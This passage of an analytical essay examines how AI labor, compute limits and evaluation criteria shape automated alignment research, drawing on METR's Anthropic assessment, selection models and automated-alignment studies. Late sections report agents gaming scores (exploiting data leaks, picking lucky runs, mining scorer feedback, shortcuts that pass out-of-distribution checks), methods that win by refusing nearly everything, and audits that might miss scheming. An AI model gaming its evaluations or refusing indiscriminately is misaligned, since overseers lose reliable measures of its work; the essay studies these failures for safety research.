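With short tests, even a heavy bias against agenda 7 hardly matters, because the agenda gets at least one test unless the team gives it less than 1/20,000 of the budget. With long tests, the same bias nearly always keeps agenda 7 from being tested. A team with no bias would run one long test per agenda and have a 10% chance of seeing agenda 7 succeed, so a team that trusts the early ranking loses most of that small chance.

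In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues used only half-hour tests, so training all 1,601 methods took about 800 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the budget in the example. They warned that harder alignment failures may need long runs. Their evidence that agents recover from a poor starting idea therefore comes from short tests, where early rankings matter least.

The team could also combine the two kinds of test, spending 2,000 GPU-hours on 4,000 short tests and the remaining 8,000 GPU-hours on long tests of the eight ideas that did best. This is a good plan if short tests rank ideas roughly as long ones would. But if agenda 7 produces good results only in long runs, the short tests will eliminate it.

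### How far labor can replace compute

Abundant labor might make up for scarce compute. A thousand copies of an AI researcher could choose experiments more carefully, design them better, or find smaller ones that provide the same information. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which companies increase compute per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

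A standard formula for the research effort *F* that a company gets from compute *K* and labor *L*, here with equal weights, is:

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Start with *K* and *L* both at 1, which makes *F* equal to 1, then multiply labor and leave compute alone:

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
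| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can at most double, however many copies the company runs, and at zero, extra copies add nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got the estimates in the top and bottom rows from the same data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they could estimate the elasticity from how far companies shifted toward compute. Their first model measures compute in the usual way, as a number of operations, and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second measures it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest AI models, and gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory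 but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two estimates differ because each operation became cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to pay. Meanwhile, pay made up a shrinking share of the companies' research spending. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute as compute gets cheaper seems to be using it in place of labor. If that share grows even though compute is getting more expensive, labor is probably a poor substitute for it.

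The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of their salary figures come from job postings and similar sources. They also assume that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, so they could not observe what happens when labor grows a thousandfold.

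Neither estimate is solid enough to plan around. But their disagreement points to a question researchers could test for each agenda, which is whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many for the same compute, and early rankings of agendas matter much less.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

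Anthropic has tens of thousands of agents at work, so its recent progress gives some idea of the extent to which compute limits such labor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at the company for eleven weeks up to late October 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true speed were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

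The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this guess was very uncertain.

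METR's interviews support the claim that people try more when labor is abundant. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one researcher saying that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that they now try far more of them with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

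The company is improving its models twice as fast, not 12 times as fast, and compute probably accounts for much of the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling. (Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

1. A model's abilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
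2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas for algorithms. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor gain needed by now to perhaps ten.

The second step matters most for research agendas. If compute stays fixed, nine times as much labor produces only three times as much research.

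Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because this information could help other developers go faster. As a result, the public version of the assessment largely omits the part most relevant to whether compute limits what researchers can try.

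Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. As a result, nobody outside the company has confirmed its statement that safety work received about 6% of its AI research compute in one week in July.

### Tadepalli on research compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that this does not rule out research compute as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has more ideas to test, so it has a strong reason to buy more chips or reassign existing ones to test them.

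Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labor four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If the company also quadruples its research compute, the factor is 4. On a logarithmic scale, labor then accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

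The calculation assumes that the company scales up compute as fast as AI scales up labor. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, adds that the calculation also assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. Tadepalli admits that this is probably false, since a company in a hurry has to outbid others for chips or divert them from training and customers. If costs rise, the company buys less compute, and a larger share of the credit goes to AI. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling.

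Part of the disagreement may be about which effects to credit to AI. METR may have credited it with the effects of the extra research compute, because the compute became so useful only once AI was producing ideas to test. Tadepalli considers this reading. It would also explain how METR could find no shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, since a company that can buy chips as it needs them has no shortage.

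In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include spending on serving customers and training models, so they do not show how fast research compute grew.

If Tadepalli is right, abundant labor broadens the search for ideas most when compute grows too. A safety team with four times the labor and no new chips would work 2.1 times as fast and have to choose which ideas to test, while a team that also got four times the chips could test four times as many. A neglected agenda also has its best chance when compute grows, because people can give it some of the new compute without taking any from agendas 1 and 2. That chance disappears if tests have to grow with the largest models.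 If the compute budget and the compute needed for a useful test both quadruple, the team can still run only ten tests.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Scientists outside the AI companies report something similar. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that respondents saved about seven hours a week with AI. But 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Physical experiments or data collection were the main bottleneck for nearly a quarter of respondents, and for about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

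Alignment research rarely needs a physical laboratory, so its backlog might be shorter. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can go from hypothesis to test entirely on a computer. Compute, the cost of large simulations, and the availability of good data and benchmarks still limit these fields.

The survey did not assess the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth testing. A backlog matters only if its ideas are good, because someone then has to decide which to test first, and a researcher with a long queue may well start with whatever looks most familiar. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition. These are self-reports, and the survey did not track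 which hypotheses the researchers eventually tested.

### Agendas that take decades

More compute does not help with a step that has to wait for an earlier one. Ord was unsure how much safety research depends on such sequences of steps. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, thinks it depends on them a great deal, because alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with a promising vision pursues a new direction and does little to speed up the others. Good colleagues and support might make one such researcher twice as fast.

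In a deliberately crude model, Soares supposes that every visionary's agenda would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path. The field then succeeds 30 years after the first visionary started, however many others join later. An early choice is decisive in this model because the agenda that humans began first also succeeds first.

Paths differ in length, so more attempts make it more likely that someone finds a short one. Soares accepts this but expects the gain to be modest. It would be modest if, for example, each path took between 10 and 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely. A single path would then take 30 years on average, the shortest of nine would take 14, and the shortest of 99 would take 10.4. Most of the benefit would come from the first nine attempts, and no number of copies could bring the time below 10 years. But nobody knows where the range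 starts, and if it started at six months, a large number of attempts would be far more valuable.

This reply also requires the attempts to follow different paths. Soares describes human visionaries who differ so much that they cannot help one another, whereas copies of one model tend to choose the same few methods. Ninety-nine copies following one path count as only one attempt. Soares adds that the first generation may be unable to see the workable paths, because the necessary intuitions come from the partial successes and failures of earlier programs. Nobody might then be able to propose agenda 7 until they have learned from the failure of agenda 3.

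### Faster copies and more copies

Soares's model is about adding people. AI researchers can also think faster, which shortens every step of a path that thinking can shorten. Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) is a thought experiment about how much that would help when compute is fixed. It compares three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
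|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a hypothetical future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after 200,000 AI copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, have taken over the research. The copies do 50 years of thinking in a calendar year, but the company has no more compute than before, so they have a fiftieth as much compute for each year of thinking.

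Most people feel that SlowCorp would achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp would, despite having the same total compute, and Greenblatt's guess is at most a tenth as much. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a similar gain unless today's speed and staffing are special. Greenblatt concludes that AutomatedCorp would make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who thinks compute would prevent this has to explain why more labor would stop being so valuable at exactly the level that human companies have now.

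One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced labor and compute, so a large cut in either would slow research much more than a large increase would speed it up. Similarly, a farmer would lose much more wheat from a hundredfold cut in water than he would gain from a hundredfold increase. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 without either labor or compute becoming useless.

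A commenter objected that near-frontier experiments are scarce and that their number has not grown like that. The commenter doubted that anyone could have invented tool use or reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because such models are too weak to show whether the ideas work. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size, giving up roughly four years of algorithmic progress.

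That answer suits a company trying to build the most capable model, but it suits alignment less well, because alignment methods have to work on the models companies deploy. Anthropic's April result did not transfer cleanly from small models to models the size of deployed ones, so a safety team can't always work on smaller models instead.

Most of the advantage in the comparison comes from speed. To allow for the difficulty of dividing up research, Greenblatt effectively assumes that, beyond 4,000 people, multiplying the staff by *n* is equivalent to making researchers only *n*^0.3 times as fast. Fifty times as many researchers are then equivalent to researchers who are 50^0.3, or about 3.2, times as fast, whereas the copies in the example really are 50 times as fast. A thousandfold increase in parallel copies would be equivalent to a speedup of about 8 times, or about 126 times with the milder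 exponent of 0.7 that Greenblatt uses for smaller teams. Cotra similarly says that a tenfold labor gain at Anthropic means that researchers get through ten days of work in a day, and that the company probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

Economists often include such a penalty in models of research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. The model covers the compute used to run AI researchers but deliberately omits bottlenecks in experiments, so its penalty is separate from any shortage of chips.

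For an agenda that nobody has tried, the cause of the penalty matters as much as its size. If a thousand copies achieve little because they all have the same idea, they may never try agenda 7. If they achieve little because each agenda requires long chains of steps, they may try agenda 7 but run out of time. A single exponent doesn't distinguish between these cases. Greenblatt assumes that developers have solved the problem of copies thinking alike, but the experiments on idea collapse give little reason to take this for granted. Another commenter suspected that a thousand AI research groups would produce the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one.

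Faster thinking also shrinks a head start, as long as thinking is what takes the time. Suppose agendas 1 and 7 each need 30 years of human work, and people have already put five years into agenda 1. Copies that think 50 times as fast then take over both, but they still have to wait just as long for training runs or slow measurements.

| Share of the work that is waiting | Agenda 1 finishes after | Agenda 7 finishes after |
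|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 7.2 months |
| 2% | 11.9 months | 14.3 months |
| 10% | 35 months | 42 months |

If none of the work is waiting, the head start shrinks from five years to about five weeks, and both agendas finish within a 12-month crunch time. If 2% of the work is waiting, agenda 1 finishes just in time and agenda 7 is two months late, so which agenda is ready depends on the choice humans made five years earlier. If 10% is waiting, neither agenda is ready, and the early choice affects only which one is further along.

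These shares are invented, but they suggest that a small amount of unavoidable waiting can matter more than a large number of copies. Running more experiments in parallel helps only where they do not depend on one another. In the bandit models, a few rounds of feedback provided most of the benefit, and a research team would similarly want its first results early enough to act on them. A 1,000-GPU-hour test takes nearly six weeks on one chip and ten hours on a hundred, if the work divides evenly, so a company with plenty of chips can reduce some of the elapsed time.

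### Wentworth and Teixeira on outsiders

If companies reserve their chips for the agendas they already favor, outsiders might still pursue the rest. John Wentworth (johnswentworth) and Lucas Teixeira disagreed about this in the comments on Vladimir_Nesov's post. Wentworth expected public models to be enough, while Teixeira expected the companies' control of compute to leave outsiders behind.

Wentworth replied that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Facebook all have plenty of compute and don't act as one, so outsiders need only one of them to keep selling access. Building models and using them take different skills, so it makes economic sense for developers to sell to specialists. Wentworth also doubted that compute would be a bottleneck for alignment research.

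Teixeira answered that even if outsiders get faster, what matters is whether alignment research keeps up with work on more capable systems, and that the companies will have put far more compute into the capabilities work. On this view, a neglected agenda still needs the support of a company's leaders.

Another commenter described how public access to models might end. A model could become so useful for cyberattacks that selling it brings lawsuits and political pressure, or so good at business that its developer earns more by using it in-house. Companies might also sell their best models only to large, vetted customers. Even if outsiders still get access, a fixed delay puts them further behind as progress accelerates. If companies improve their models twice as fast, an outsider who gets each model 90 days late is as far behind as one who got it 180 days late at the old pace.

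As of late 2026, there is evidence for both sides. Companies still sell very capable models to the public, as Wentworth expected. But they also have stronger unreleased ones, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration drew on such models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. That figure is loose, but a gap anywhere near that size would favor Teixeira's view.

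Much of the dispute depends on what resources an agenda needs. An outsider has to pay for both agents and the chips to run their experiments. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 10,000 GPU-hours in the opening example would cost $30,000, which a small nonprofit could afford. Wentworth's doubt about compute is also reasonable for theoretical work such as agent foundations, which needs few large experiments. If agenda 7 is this kind of work, a handful of outsiders with public models could develop it. But if it needs tests on unreleased models, or training runs near the size of the largest ones, someone inside a company has to provide the access and chips.

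## How the choice of evaluation criteria selects among directions

A team with enough chips to test 10,000 ideas still has to choose which ones to develop, and it will usually choose those with the highest scores. The quality of the chosen ideas depends on how many the team scored and how closely the scores track what the team cares about. AI labor increases the number of ideas without necessarily making the scoring more accurate.

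### What the top scorer is worth

Let *V* be the true value of an idea and *S* its score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation *r*, so that the score ranks ideas perfectly if *r* = 1 and carries no information if *r* = 0. Then

*V* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) *e*

where *e* is the part of the value that the score misses, a standard normal variable independent of *S*. If the team scores *N* independent ideas and takes the top one, it selects for a high *S* but not for a high *e*, which still averages zero. The expected value of the winner is therefore

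E[*V*] = *r* × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws.

| Ideas scored | *m*(*N*) | Winner's value at *r* = 0.3 | At *r* = 0.5 | At *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

Ten ideas and a score with *r* = 0.8 give 1.23, while 10,000 ideas and a score with *r* = 0.3 give 1.16. With the worse score, the team would need almost 30,000 ideas to reach 1.23. More ideas still help whenever *r* is above zero, and they increase the benefit of a better score. Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.77 with ten ideas and 1.93 with 10,000.

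The same arithmetic can affect which agenda a team prefers. Suppose the field's main benchmark was developed around agenda 1, and its scores correlate with ideas' true value at 0.8 on that agenda but only 0.3 on agenda 7. Ideas on the two agendas are equally good on average and equally varied. AI researchers produce 10,000 ideas on each agenda, and the team develops the top scorer from each and eventually learns what it was worth. The top scorer is worth 3.08 on average for agenda 1 and 1.16 for agenda 7, so the team concludes that agenda 7 is worse, although the best idea in each pool is worth 3.85 on average.

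The benchmark in this example is less informative about agenda 7 than about agenda 1, but it isn't biased against it, since average scores are the same on both. For agenda 7's winner to match agenda 1's, its ideas would have to be 1.93 standard deviations better on average. With only ten ideas per agenda, 0.77 would be enough. If these assumptions hold, more AI labor makes an early choice of criterion matter more.

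### When the score fails at the extremes

The formula assumes that the ideas are independent, but ideas from copies of one model may not be. It also assumes that the score is as informative about exceptional ideas as about ordinary ones. This second assumption is a strong one because the winner nearly always comes from the top of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, the winner ranks above the 99th percentile of scores about half the time. A score could therefore work well for ideas below that percentile and still select a poor one.

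The analysis models each candidate's score as its true value, which lies within a fixed range, plus an independent error. It then derives what happens as the number of candidates grows.

- If errors follow a normal distribution, the winner keeps getting better, approaching the best value possible.
- If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, the winner improves and then levels off above the average.
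- If errors have heavy tails, so that enormous ones are rare but not negligible, the winner's expected value eventually returns to that of a candidate picked at random.

A very high score can come from a very good idea or from a very large scoring error. If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a record score almost requires a good idea as well, but if their distribution is heavy-tailed, a single huge error is the more likely explanation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a similar result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for someone who accepts everything above a threshold and keeps raising it.

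Gui and colleagues show that selection can do worse than chance, even with normally distributed errors, if the errors vary most for candidates of low true value. This condition seems plausible in research, since a careless experiment has more ways to produce a spectacular false result than a careful one.

Such failures seem uncommon in the settings researchers have tested. When Gui and colleagues examined real AI answers and the models that score them, they found few failures at the top of the range, all in code generation. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two scoring models. But in one controlled test, Gui and colleagues had a scoring model read answers to math problems without the questions. Its picks were most accurate with four candidates, and by 256 candidates accuracy had fallen by six percentage points. With the questions included, accuracy did not decline significantly.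 In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a larger pool of possible robot actions made the selection favor actions with overoptimistic scores. Choosing at random among several high scorers helped only modestly.

None of these tests shows what happens with 10,000 research ideas. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare way to exploit a score depends on how rare it is and on the number of attempts. If one idea in 10,000 exploits a flaw in a benchmark and gets the top score, a pool of 100 ideas has a 1% chance of containing such an idea, and a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A benchmark could therefore work well for years in a small human field and fail in the first week of automated research. For this reason, Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating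 a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

### Scannell and Bosley on drug discovery

Drug companies have already seen a huge increase in the number of candidates they can test. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) model how a company screens molecules before trying any in patients. They define the validity of the screen as the correlation between molecules' screening results and their eventual clinical outcomes. The company accepts molecules that score above a threshold, and the model gives the share of accepted molecules that work in patients. With a stricter threshold, the company has to screen more molecules for each one it accepts, perhaps 10,000.

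Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved decisions more than screening ten times as many molecules. Their abstract goes further and says that such a change can offset even a 100-fold difference in throughput. Both claims can be checked by recalculating the model for a case in which 1% of all molecules would work and the company at first accepts the top one in 10,000:

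| Change | Share of accepted molecules that work, starting at *r* = 0.2 | Starting at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 35% |
| 10 times the throughput | 7% | 46% |
| 100 times the throughput | 9% | 57% |
| Correlation higher by 0.1 | 12% | 52% |

The tenfold claim holds in both columns, but the 100-fold claim holds only for the weaker screen. Higher throughput therefore makes up for a lack of validity least well when validity is low, which is also when a company might be most tempted to rely on throughput. Scannell and Bosley found that throughput helps most when the screen is already good and successful molecules are very rare.

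Several mediocre tests are no substitute for a good one either. In one of their examples, a company using a single test that correlates with the outcome at 0.9 has to screen 14 molecules per success. With three tests that correlate at 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, it has to screen 70. Adding a second test can even make decisions worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome. An alignment team might make this mistake by adding a fourth benchmark that resembles the first three.

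Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of a new drug rose almost 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, while DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster and chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules. They suspect that valid disease models fell out of use because they led to cures, after which research moved on to diseases with poor models. This remains a hypothesis, since their calculations show only that a small fall in validity could outweigh an enormous gain in throughput. If alignment follows the same pattern, researchers will first fix the failures that are easy to measure, and later work will depend on worse tests.

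### AlphaGo Zero and the discarded openings

In Go, automated search discarded human choices. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes its successor, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, the successor won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

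In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human players had developed. It played some of them often for a while, but eventually played variations previously unknown to human players more often. The researchers also trained a similar network to imitate expert moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced a more general program that started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

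The search could do this because the goal was to win, the rules define a win exactly, and checking for one takes almost no computation. During play, AlphaGo Zero used a proxy, an estimate of who was winning, but each of the 4.9 million games in its three-day training run ended in an actual win or loss that corrected the estimate.

AlphaGo Zero started without human strategy, so its success shows that search didn't need the human choices, but not whether search would have escaped them. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture but also human games and hand-built features, and it lost to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Some of the human influence may therefore have persisted in AlphaGo Master even with a perfect criterion, though differences in training could also explain the result.

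### Alignment without a final score

Carlsmith describes "number-go-up" research, which people judge only by whether a metric improved, as easier to evaluate than empirical or conceptual research. Go is the purest example, and a lot of work on making AI more capable comes close. Much alignment research is empirical, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work. Their record of agreeing on conceptual questions is much weaker.

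Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether it was done well, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photo contains a bus, but on others human judgment is systematically wrong. They place the central tasks of alignment research in this harder group because nobody can safely give a dangerous AI real power to see what it does. Researchers have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the system they care about.

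Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among these hard tasks, including deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the research is broad enough. Choosing between agendas 1 and 7 is therefore a task on which they expect human judgment to be systematically flawed. This means *r* in the formula may be low, though its value is unknown.

They also expect the errors to be harder to find than those in human research. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. AI researchers may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't know to look for them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after experiments and then special relativity. Alignment researchers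 may not have that much time, because a developer could deploy a dangerous system based on a mistaken safety assessment.

Correlated errors make this worse. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is not scheming, and each had a 30% chance of missing any scheming that was there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a schemer is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false in a way that would hide the scheming, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Copies of one model, working from the same literature, might well share such an assumption. An agenda with ten studies that agree can then look far more reliable than one with two, even if the ten provide little more evidence than a single study.

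Chen and colleagues argue that their August study avoids the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because it used a benchmark rather than fallible human judgment to determine whether a fix worked. This removes one source of error, but the benchmark may not measure the failure that people are worried about.

### How far the scores carried over

Anthropic's two studies tested this by taking methods that scored well and trying them elsewhere. The agents' best score in April, a performance gap recovered of 0.97, was on chat data. Anthropic reports that the two highest-scoring methods did as follows on other kinds of data:

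| | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47, double the human baseline |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full study it scored 0.78 on chat data and another method scored 0.93.) The method relied on the strong model's own preferences between answers, which were too weak to be useful on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out these preferences badly, and they tried only one method, so the result doesn't show that the agents' ideas fail at scale. It fits their observation that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had.

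The agents also gamed the score. They found patterns in the data that revealed correct answers without the weak supervisor, picked lucky runs out of many, and used feedback from the scoring system to learn about answers they weren't supposed to have. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent cheating, but none of them had predicted these methods, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. More worryingly, some of the shortcuts on math and coding also worked on test problems chosen to be unlike the training ones, and testing on such problems is the usual way to detect shortcuts.

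In August, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and about two-thirds of those cases involved rerunning a model in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues reported none of the flagged methods as successes. The low rate is encouraging, though they add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Even honest agents can get worse results when they rely on an imperfect score. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI agents competed on machine-learning tasks and chose their final entries by a validation score that they had also used to guide their work. Choosing by the true test score instead would have raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This overfitting is not always severe. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between validation and true performance stays small in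 ordinary machine-learning research when in principle it could be large.

### One benchmark or several

One experiment in the August study comes close to isolating the choice of criterion. Chen and colleagues normally scored each team on three to five benchmarks, and for all ten alignment failures the winning method then beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark. They scored another team on only one benchmark. That team tried to reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team never saw, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

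Three teams of eight agents each then worked on jailbreaks. They had the same model and the same failure to fix, and differed only in which benchmark scored them. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on the measures it had not seen was almost exactly zero. Labor was plentiful, since the teams produced 1,188 proposals and trained 453 models in total, but the criterion that people had picked at the start still determined what kind of improvement each team found.

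Models could also score higher on two of the three benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. Chen and colleagues used a separate check to reject any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On those two benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29% and 43%. Without this check, selection would have favored methods that make models refuse nearly everything.

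Using several benchmarks helped a great deal, but the very top of the ranking may still have meant little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points on the leaderboard and ran a separate audit, in which lower scores are safer:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
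| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones, but the winner was little or no better than a decent method. We would expect this if the score loses information at the extremes. But Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per failure, and they leave the question open because the gains at the top might be real but too small for the audit to detect.

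They had more success on a production-grade model than the April study did. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. This is impressive for an agent weaker than the model it was training, but the score came from the kind of audit the agent was optimizing for, so it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in unseen situations than the tests on hidden benchmarks are.

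### Criteria as early choices

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving to the design of evaluations. If they are right, the early choices that last longest may be choices of metric.

Human researchers introduced the metric "performance gap recovered" in a 2023 paper, and Anthropic's agents were still trying to raise it in 2026. The agents abandoned the methods people had tried but kept the metric because they had no authority to change it. Most of the benchmarks in the August study also date from 2023 to 2025.

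Benchmarks also determine which problems automated researchers can work on. Chen and colleagues included a failure only if it had public benchmarks that met certain conditions. For example, the untrained model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9, which left room to improve and gave some sign that improvement was possible. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude failures that are too new, rare or minor in current models for anyone to have built a test. Chen and colleagues list this among the main ways their approach could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. If agenda 7 is about such a failure, it gets no automated work until somebody writes a test.

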